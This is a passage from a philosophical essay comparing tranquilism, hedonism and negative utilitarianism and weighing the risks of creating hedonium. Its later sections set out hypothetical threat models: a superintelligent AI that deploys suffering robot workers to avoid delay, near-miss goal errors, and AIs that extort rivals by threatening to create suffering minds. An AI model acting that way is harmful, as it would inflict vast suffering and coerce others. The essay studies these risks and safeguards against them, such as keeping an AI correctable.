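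### What this means for hedonium

Creating hedonium is a decision of this kind. If hedonium is free of craving, tranquilism implies that it is flawless. But calm minds made from the same matter would be flawless too, and so would a star system with no minds in it, if we accept the extension. In the earlier example, converting that system into hedonium added 1,000 units to both the classical and the negative-leaning scores. On the tranquilist scale, it adds nothing, and neither does converting a billion more. Hedonium would be an improvement only if it replaced minds in distress, and calming those minds would be just as good.

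Hedonium might also rate below zero under tranquilism, however intense its pleasure, if that pleasure always came with a wish for more. Nobody knows whether Bostrom's pared-down minds would be too simple to crave anything. Pearce's gradients of bliss would avoid a negative rating only if a creature could drop from one level of bliss to a slightly lower one without feeling any need to return.

### Does pleasure show us that it is good?

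Hedonists think anyone can discover that pleasure is good by paying attention to it. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu argues that introspection is reliable about what our experiences are like, and that we can learn from it that pleasure is good, just as we can learn the volume of a sound we hear. Galileo trusted his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it had proved accurate about distant things on Earth. Likewise, Sinhababu argues, we should trust introspection about value because it is reliable about experiences such as sounds.

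Sinhababu then argues that no source of moral beliefs other than introspection is reliable. Whole societies have thought genocide permissible, so the processes that produce most moral beliefs must often go wrong. Evolution also shaped those processes to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, which doesn't guarantee that the resulting beliefs are true. If we can trust only introspection, pleasure is probably the only good thing.

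In his later writing, Gloor replies that "pleasure is good" can mean that pleasure is unobjectionable in itself and that we often come to want it, which hardly anyone disputes. It can also mean that more pleasure is always better and that anyone who doesn't value it is making a mistake. Introspection may support the first claim, but examining a feeling can't show anyone how everybody should treat pleasure throughout their lives, which is what the second claim is about. Gloor says that if only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short and easy one over working hard to reach millions of years of happiness, though he doesn't think pleasure feels any different to him than to a hedonist.

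He also objects that Sinhababu's argument assumes moral realism, since moral disagreement proves that someone is wrong only if there are moral facts. Gloor, like Tomasik, is an anti-realist. He doesn't object to people who adopt hedonism as their own goal, only to those who say it is the right goal for everyone.

In another of his later examples, two lovers have spent ten years searching for each other and have just given up. Each is about to enter a machine that will provide a perfect life, including a blissful reunion with a simulated version of the other. You know that they are standing a few kilometres apart. Gloor thinks it perfectly defensible to tell them, even though the simulated reunions would come sooner. If he is right, experience isn't all that matters, which is a problem for hedonism as a complete theory of value. It would also be a problem for tranquilism if Gloor presented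 tranquilism as complete.

Other people look inward and report the opposite of what Sinhababu finds. Vinding (2022), in *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, examines supposedly positive feelings, including excitement, gratitude, love and orgasm. He accepts that they exist and can be overwhelming, but finds nothing in them that makes them the opposite of suffering. He thinks that just as nothing can be quieter than complete silence, no experience can be further from suffering than one that contains none.

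Vinding concedes that "is not the opposite of" works in both directions, so his argument alone gives no reason to start from suffering rather than pleasure. He answers that the presence of suffering is a problem while the absence of pleasure is not, which hedonists deny. The disagreement also weakens Sinhababu's case. He distrusts other sources of moral belief because they produce conflicting results, but introspection on pleasure seems to produce them too.

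The same standard applies to Gloor, so if introspection can't show that everyone should pursue pleasure, it can't show that everyone should care about cravings either. He seems to accept this. In an online discussion, he wrote that he would already be happy if more people granted that hedonism rests on a judgment call just as much as tranquilism does.

### Wanting more, and life's best moments

Gloor pictures a craving as an arrow pointing away from the present experience. Perhaps pleasure is an arrow pointing towards it, a wish for the experience to continue. If so, pleasure would be as central to motivation as suffering, and tranquilism would leave out half of what motivates us.

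Gloor replies that some positive feelings involve no wish to prolong them. Certain sleeping pills produce intense comfort, yet people who take them rarely fight off sleep to enjoy it for longer. When he gave this example in the online discussion, a classical utilitarian answered that trying to stay awake is pointless because it would destroy the pleasant feeling. Another reader who had tried it reported that the struggle was unpleasant enough to cancel out the enjoyment. Gloor maintained that the pleasure itself lets him relax, and that the urge to prolong it comes from other things, such as a fear of missing out or a habit of optimizing one's life. He suspects that people who always feel a little restless will find this hard to recognize.

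Gloor's other reply would work even if every pleasure did contain a wish to continue, because we would still have to decide whether creating a satisfied craving is better than preventing one. He acknowledges that no brain scan could settle that, and that a hedonist might agree with most of his psychology and still value happiness more than Gloor does.

Holding your newborn child, or reuniting with the love of your life after years apart, matters far more than eating pizza. Gloor answers that such moments owe much of their power to what they mean in a person's life. If false memories gave you the same feelings, those feelings would lose much of their appeal. That seems right, but some appeal would remain, and a hedonist will say that it reflects the value of the pleasure. Gloor's reply works better against hedonium, which would consist entirely of bliss, with no life to give it meaning.

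Depression looks like a counterexample, since a deeply apathetic person may feel terrible and want nothing. Gloor says she lacks drive or hope but still urgently needs to feel different, because otherwise we wouldn't call her state bad. This comes close to making the theory true by definition, because no experience could count against it if every bad one must contain a craving, however little sign of one there is. He handles anticipation more convincingly. Someone happily planning a holiday is imagining a pleasure she doesn't have, but she already feels good and doesn't need her mood to change.

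### Is anyone ever fully content?

Gloor allows that bliss is more pleasant than calm but denies that it is better. Knutsson (2022) argues that no experience even feels better than a completely undisturbed one. He defends this claim against the old objection to Epicurus that someone who is already warm, well fed and comfortable would surely feel better after being given a chocolate.

Knutsson uses "undisturbed" to mean free of a long list of feelings, including 52 from an encyclopedia entry on hedonism and dozens he adds, from impatience to feeling unlucky. You can be warm and well fed and still be bored or have a stiff neck, so the chocolate may just be taking your mind off one of these. Knutsson says he notices some disturbance whenever he pays attention to his experience. Some of the people he asked said the same, but one reported that he sometimes notices none, for instance in meditation.

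Metzinger (2017), on whom Gloor draws, thinks that many states we call neutral contain mild frustration that we have stopped noticing. In a small pilot study in Mainz, advanced philosophy students received ten text messages a day for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would take the moment just before the message into a life after death. They said yes to about 31% of the moments on average, and individual totals ranged from 0 to 36. This suggests that ordinary life is less enjoyable than people assume, though philosophy students are an unusual sample and the question sets a high bar, since students might say no even to moments when they were content.

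If Knutsson and Metzinger are right, the chocolate example fails because the person wasn't undisturbed to begin with. But then hardly anyone has had an undisturbed experience to compare with bliss, and we can't check Knutsson's claim either. His defence also assumes that people overlook their own feelings, which should make us less confident in tranquilists' reports of their own.

Experienced meditators may be best placed to compare contentment with bliss. In *Notes on equanimity from the inside*, Torges (2026) compares tranquilism with his experience halfway through his second ten-day meditation retreat, when he reached a deep equanimity in which nothing seemed to need changing. His back still hurt, but that felt all right. He had already felt bliss and joy on the retreat, and he found equanimity clearly preferable, though not because it was more pleasant. Bliss had made him want more of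 it and feel that it should exist everywhere, whereas equanimity produced no such urge and he felt no loss when it ended.

Torges thinks tranquilism explains his preference for equanimity over bliss better than hedonism does. It does if his bliss came with a craving for more, because tranquilism then ranks the bliss lower, as he did. But if any of the bliss was free of craving, tranquilism has to rate that part as equal to equanimity, and Torges preferred equanimity. He doesn't make clear in his essay whether all of the bliss involved craving. He also says that equanimity made ranking states of the world seem out of place, and tranquilism still ranks them.

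At one point in the meditation, Torges saw images of all his friends dying horribly and felt no distress. That moment was perfect by the tranquilist standard. He gives the experience significant weight as evidence about what is valuable, but he isn't sure whether going further in this direction would bring wisdom or confusion.

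## Why might trying to create hedonium be dangerous, and what do these views recommend instead?

Perfect hedonium would contain no suffering, though Gloor and Tomasik might think it a poor use of resources. They worry about the process of creating it. Someone would have to send machines across the Galaxy to take planets apart and turn them into computers, with instructions about which states of mind to produce. The machines might suffer as they worked, and the instructions might be wrong.

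An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, reserve the term for severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. A future could contain that much suffering and still be overwhelmingly happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but those beings would outnumber today's human population by more than a thousand trillion to one.

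If each of these beings counts for one unit of pleasure or suffering, the future scores above zero on the negative-leaning formula until k passes ten billion. Even someone who weights suffering a million times as heavily as pleasure would prefer this future to an empty universe. An s-risk can therefore be a terrible part of a future that most people would want. Only a pure negative utilitarian, or someone who thinks those lives fall beyond a threshold, must prefer the empty universe.

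### Suffering along the way

Sotala and Gloor describe one danger that comes directly from maximizing pleasure. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, has classical utilitarianism as its goal. That goal gives it reason to avoid suffering, but also reason to hurry. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10^14 potential lives. If the quickest robots to build feel pain, and designing painless ones would take another year, waiting would lose about 3 × 10^21 lives. If one miserable life cancels one happy life, the AI should launch the suffering robots unless doing so would add more than 3 × 10^21 miserable lives.

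Robots might feel pain because pain guides behaviour in animals and may be the simplest way to do so. Sotala and Gloor also draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. In a workforce centrally controlled by an AI, fear might therefore be very useful and joy mostly unnecessary. This depends on whether such machines could feel anything. Suffering might be rare among them if it requires a particular kind of self-awareness, but it could be extremely widespread if very simple programs can suffer.

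Most of this would also be true of an AI maximizing paperclips. It too would need probes, factories and workers, and it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth for research, including the suffering of wild animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls risks of suffering as a by-product incidental s-risks and compares them to factory farming. By 2020, farmers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, though hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer. A pleasure-maximizing AI would at least treat its workers' suffering as bad, whereas the paperclip AI would give up nothing to prevent it.

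Pearce's gradients of bliss might solve the problem by giving workers a range of pleasant feelings to guide their behavior. Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, doubts it would last. Evolution produced suffering as well as happiness, which suggests that suffering may give those who feel it some advantage. If it does, groups that keep it could outcompete groups that abolish it, unless somebody has enough power to stop the competition.

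### Near misses, threats and cruelty

A near miss happens when an attempt to give a powerful AI good values almost succeeds but contains an error that causes great suffering. Gloor gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many happy minds as possible. If it understood "as many as possible" better than "happy", it might fill galaxies with minds in conditions that made some of them miserable. An AI with a random goal would have no reason to create so many minds, so pursuing pleasure adds this danger.

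An attempt to create hedonium might produce suffering by mistake. The behaviour of Tomasik's simple learning program doesn't reveal where hedonic zero, the point between pleasure and suffering, lies. Engineers who chose the wrong zero point could fill a star system with mild suffering while believing they had succeeded.

Near misses can also happen with goals other than pleasure. Sotala and Gloor cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that if a system had a complete description of what humans value and tried to maximize those values, one flipped sign would make it seek out whatever humans consider worst. An AI that learned its values from history could also learn some bad ones. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might cause improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain.

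Gloor expects most errors of this kind to cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals would, and only particularly unlucky ones to cause more. He presents the happy-minds case as a question for further research. That case is a reason to be careful about hedonium, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a mistake is.

People and AIs might also cause suffering on purpose. If every living person received a galaxy to rule as they liked, a few would probably use theirs for torture. An AI in a conflict might create suffering minds, or threaten to, to extort concessions from an opponent who cared about those minds. A hedonium-building AI would be vulnerable to such threats because it counts suffering as bad, but so would any compassionate AI, including one designed only to reduce suffering. These dangers arise in any large future where several powers compete.

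### Does pain cost less than pleasure?

Shulman's question about energy matters because matter optimized for pleasure or pain could produce far more of it than ordinary minds do. If future civilizations made even modest amounts of hedonium and dolorium, these might contain most of the pleasure and pain in the universe.

Suppose civilizations devote 2% of their energy to hedonium and 1% to dolorium, which cruel people or extortionists might want. If a joule produces equal amounts of pleasure and pain, there will be twice as much pleasure as pain. If pain takes a third as much energy to produce, there will be 1.5 times as much pain as pleasure. As Sotala and Gloor summarize Shulman's argument, equal efficiency means that even a slight tendency towards benevolence could make the total positive. That is enough for a classical utilitarian, but someone who gives pain twenty times the weight of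 pleasure (k = 20) would, even at equal efficiency, need civilizations to devote more than twenty times as much energy to hedonium as to dolorium.

Shulman expects pleasure and pain to be equally efficient to produce because he sees no reason, apart from our evolutionary history, for one to take more resources than the other. Gloor mentions a further evolutionary argument for Shulman's view. An animal that could give itself bliss at will might stop looking for food, whereas no animal is tempted to put itself in agony. There was therefore stronger selection pressure to restrict our access to extreme pleasure, and engineers could lift the restriction.

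Knutsson objects that even if finished hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient to run, hardware that produces pain might be easier to design. His doubts about units of pleasure and pain apply here too. In its reply to this argument, the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses the Epicurean view that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On that view, the comparison hardly makes sense, because there is no pleasure beyond contentment to match the worst suffering. If Shulman is right, efficient dolorium would also make extortion more effective, so his argument is a reason to think it more likely both that happiness will outweigh suffering and that there will be suffering on an astronomical scale.

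### A gamble on the future

In an invented example, colonizing space has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 units of pleasure and no suffering, and a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units of suffering and no pleasure. Staying on Earth scores zero.

| View | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 | 800 |
| Negative-leaning, k = 20 | 0.9 × 1,000 − 20 × 0.1 × 1,000 | −1,100 |
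| Pure negative | −0.1 × 1,000 | −100 |

The gamble's expected pleasure is nine times its expected suffering, so a negative-leaning utilitarian should refuse it if they give suffering more than nine times the weight of pleasure (k > 9). The Center on Long-Term Risk states the general rule that ensuring there will be a future is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the rate at which you would trade one for the other.

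People disagree enormously about that ratio. Tomasik thought a classical utilitarian would certainly put it no higher than a thousand, but the Center reports that some prominent effective altruists estimated a million to one. The Center considers this far too high because so many things could go wrong that nobody has thought of. It agrees that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, but mostly because of a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of happiness. Tomasik said his own k would be above a million, so he should refuse the gamble even on the most optimistic of these estimates.

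A 10% chance of disaster may be too high an estimate. People want to be happy and hardly anyone wants a miserable universe, so the very best outcomes should be more likely than the very worst. Gloor accepts this, noting that a future civilization would bring about a very good outcome on purpose, whereas a very bad one requires things to go wrong in specific ways. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the gamble becomes acceptable for anyone with k below 999. This should reassure people who give suffering moderate extra weight, but it makes no difference to a pure negative utilitarian.

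Good intentions are less reassuring about by-products, which can occur without anyone wanting them. The risks from many unlikely routes to disaster can also add up. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

The Center concedes that accidental happiness can add up in the same way, which is a problem for this argument. It replies that human values are complex, so far fewer arrangements of matter would be very good by our standards than very bad. That is a reasonable reply for someone who wants friendship, freedom and knowledge in the universe, but it doesn't work against a hedonist, who values only pleasure, because pleasure may be no harder to produce by accident than pain.

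In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) concludes that colonizing space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided colonization. *Omelas and Space Colonization*, an essay on his website, compares colonization to Ursula Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and says the comparison makes colonization look better than it would be.

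But space might not stay empty if humans choose not to colonize it. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humanity died out, aliens or a runaway AI might colonize space instead, possibly with worse results.

### Would an empty world be best?

If an empty universe scores zero and the expected future scores −1,100, it seems that someone should prevent that future. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. A pure negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone should apparently do so, because the dead don't suffer. A negative-leaning utilitarian reaches the same conclusion only if she expects the future to score below zero. Tranquilism, which ranks unconsciousness among the best states, also gives no reason to prefer a living world.

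Gloor answers that preventing suffering is only one part of morality. Another is respecting other people's goals and cooperating with them, and most people want humanity to survive. If the two parts are similarly important, concern about suffering can't override everyone's wishes simply because so many minds are at stake.

This is a good reason not to kill anyone, but it depends on a second principle, so someone whose only principle is to minimize suffering can't use it. It also leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged.

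Even that person has strong practical reasons to reject violence. Knutsson (2019) notes in *The world destruction argument* that if humans were gone, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them, and that if they died too, creatures capable of suffering could evolve again. Anyone trying to reduce suffering will also need other people's help, and violence would make it impossible to work with them. Gloor thinks that even a global catastrophe would probably only delay space colonization, and that the recovered civilization would likely be worse than ours at avoiding s-risks. He concludes that people who put suffering first should not try to make extinction more likely. These reasons are convincing in the real world, but they don't apply to an imaginary button that ends all life painlessly and permanently.

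Knutsson's main reply is that classical utilitarians have the same problem. If the matter in a paradise with 1,000 units of pleasure and no suffering could produce 1,001 units as hedonium, a classical utilitarian should painlessly kill everyone and make the hedonium. A pure negative utilitarian would see no reason to, since neither world contains any suffering. Knutsson himself writes about replacing people with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, and doesn't mention hedonium. He traces the argument to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Dale Jamieson.

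Some utilitarians find the prospect of replacement attractive. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that happier beings will one day take our place and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful handover in mind, but under classical utilitarianism, a peaceful handover is better than a violent one only if it affects the totals of happiness and suffering.

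Knutsson thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. We accept that a police officer may shoot an attacker who is a threat and that a vet may put down an injured animal that is in pain. But most of the people who would die if the world were destroyed are neither threatening anyone nor asking for relief.

Knutsson's reply therefore leaves both theories with the problem, but it shows that nobody should abandon negative utilitarianism for classical utilitarianism on this ground alone, which is all he sets out to prove. Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, agrees that many of the usual objections apply to both theories, and has looked for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that classical utilitarianism faces counterparts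 to these new objections too. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the totals, can reject both destruction and replacement.

### Making a large future safer

Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue space colonization in exchange for stronger safeguards, rather than try to stop it. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends a similar compromise, in which some people work to ensure that there is a future and others work on what could go wrong in it.

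Classical utilitarians should find this bargain easy to accept. A year's delay may mean 3 × 10^21 fewer lives by Bostrom's estimate, but if colonists could create happiness at a steady rate for a billion years, the delay would lose only about a billionth of the total. Spending the year on painless robots and better-tested designs would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than that. The classical utilitarian AI that launches its suffering robots at once may therefore be making a mistake by its own standards, unless it is almost certain that nothing will go wrong.

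Gloor would focus on preventing the worst outcomes, even if the alternative were to create a paradise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, and a 10% chance that space colonization leads to astronomical suffering. Reducing the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning the future where Earth continues as it is into a paradise, which would end all the suffering on just one planet.

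Some people would rather ensure that humanity survives and let wiser descendants decide how much suffering matters. Gloor replies that if wise and compassionate people end up in control, most bad outcomes will already have been avoided. The dangerous futures are those in which such people lose control, and by then it may be too late to act.

Gloor favours narrow ways of preventing suffering, because people with different values can support them. In the future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, almost everyone would welcome a way to help the unhappy ones without harming the rest, but few people would support preventing the whole future to spare them.

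For AI, these views recommend designs that fail safely. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving a system a modest fallback goal in case its main goal proves faulty. "Reduce suffering" would be a risky fallback because rival AIs could coerce the system by threatening to cause suffering. They also discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to leave a complete description of human values out of the system, so that an error reversing its goal could not direct it towards the worst outcomes. Gloor adds that people should be able to correct an AI after switching it on, and that developers should cooperate so that nobody has to rush. From a suffering-focused point of view, he expects AI safety work to be roughly neutral or slightly good if it ignores near misses, and very good if it takes care to avoid them.

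Sotala and Gloor also want more research into what suffering is and which kinds of mind can experience it. If gradients of bliss could guide a machine as well as pain does, even an AI trying to build hedonium quickly would not need workers that suffer.
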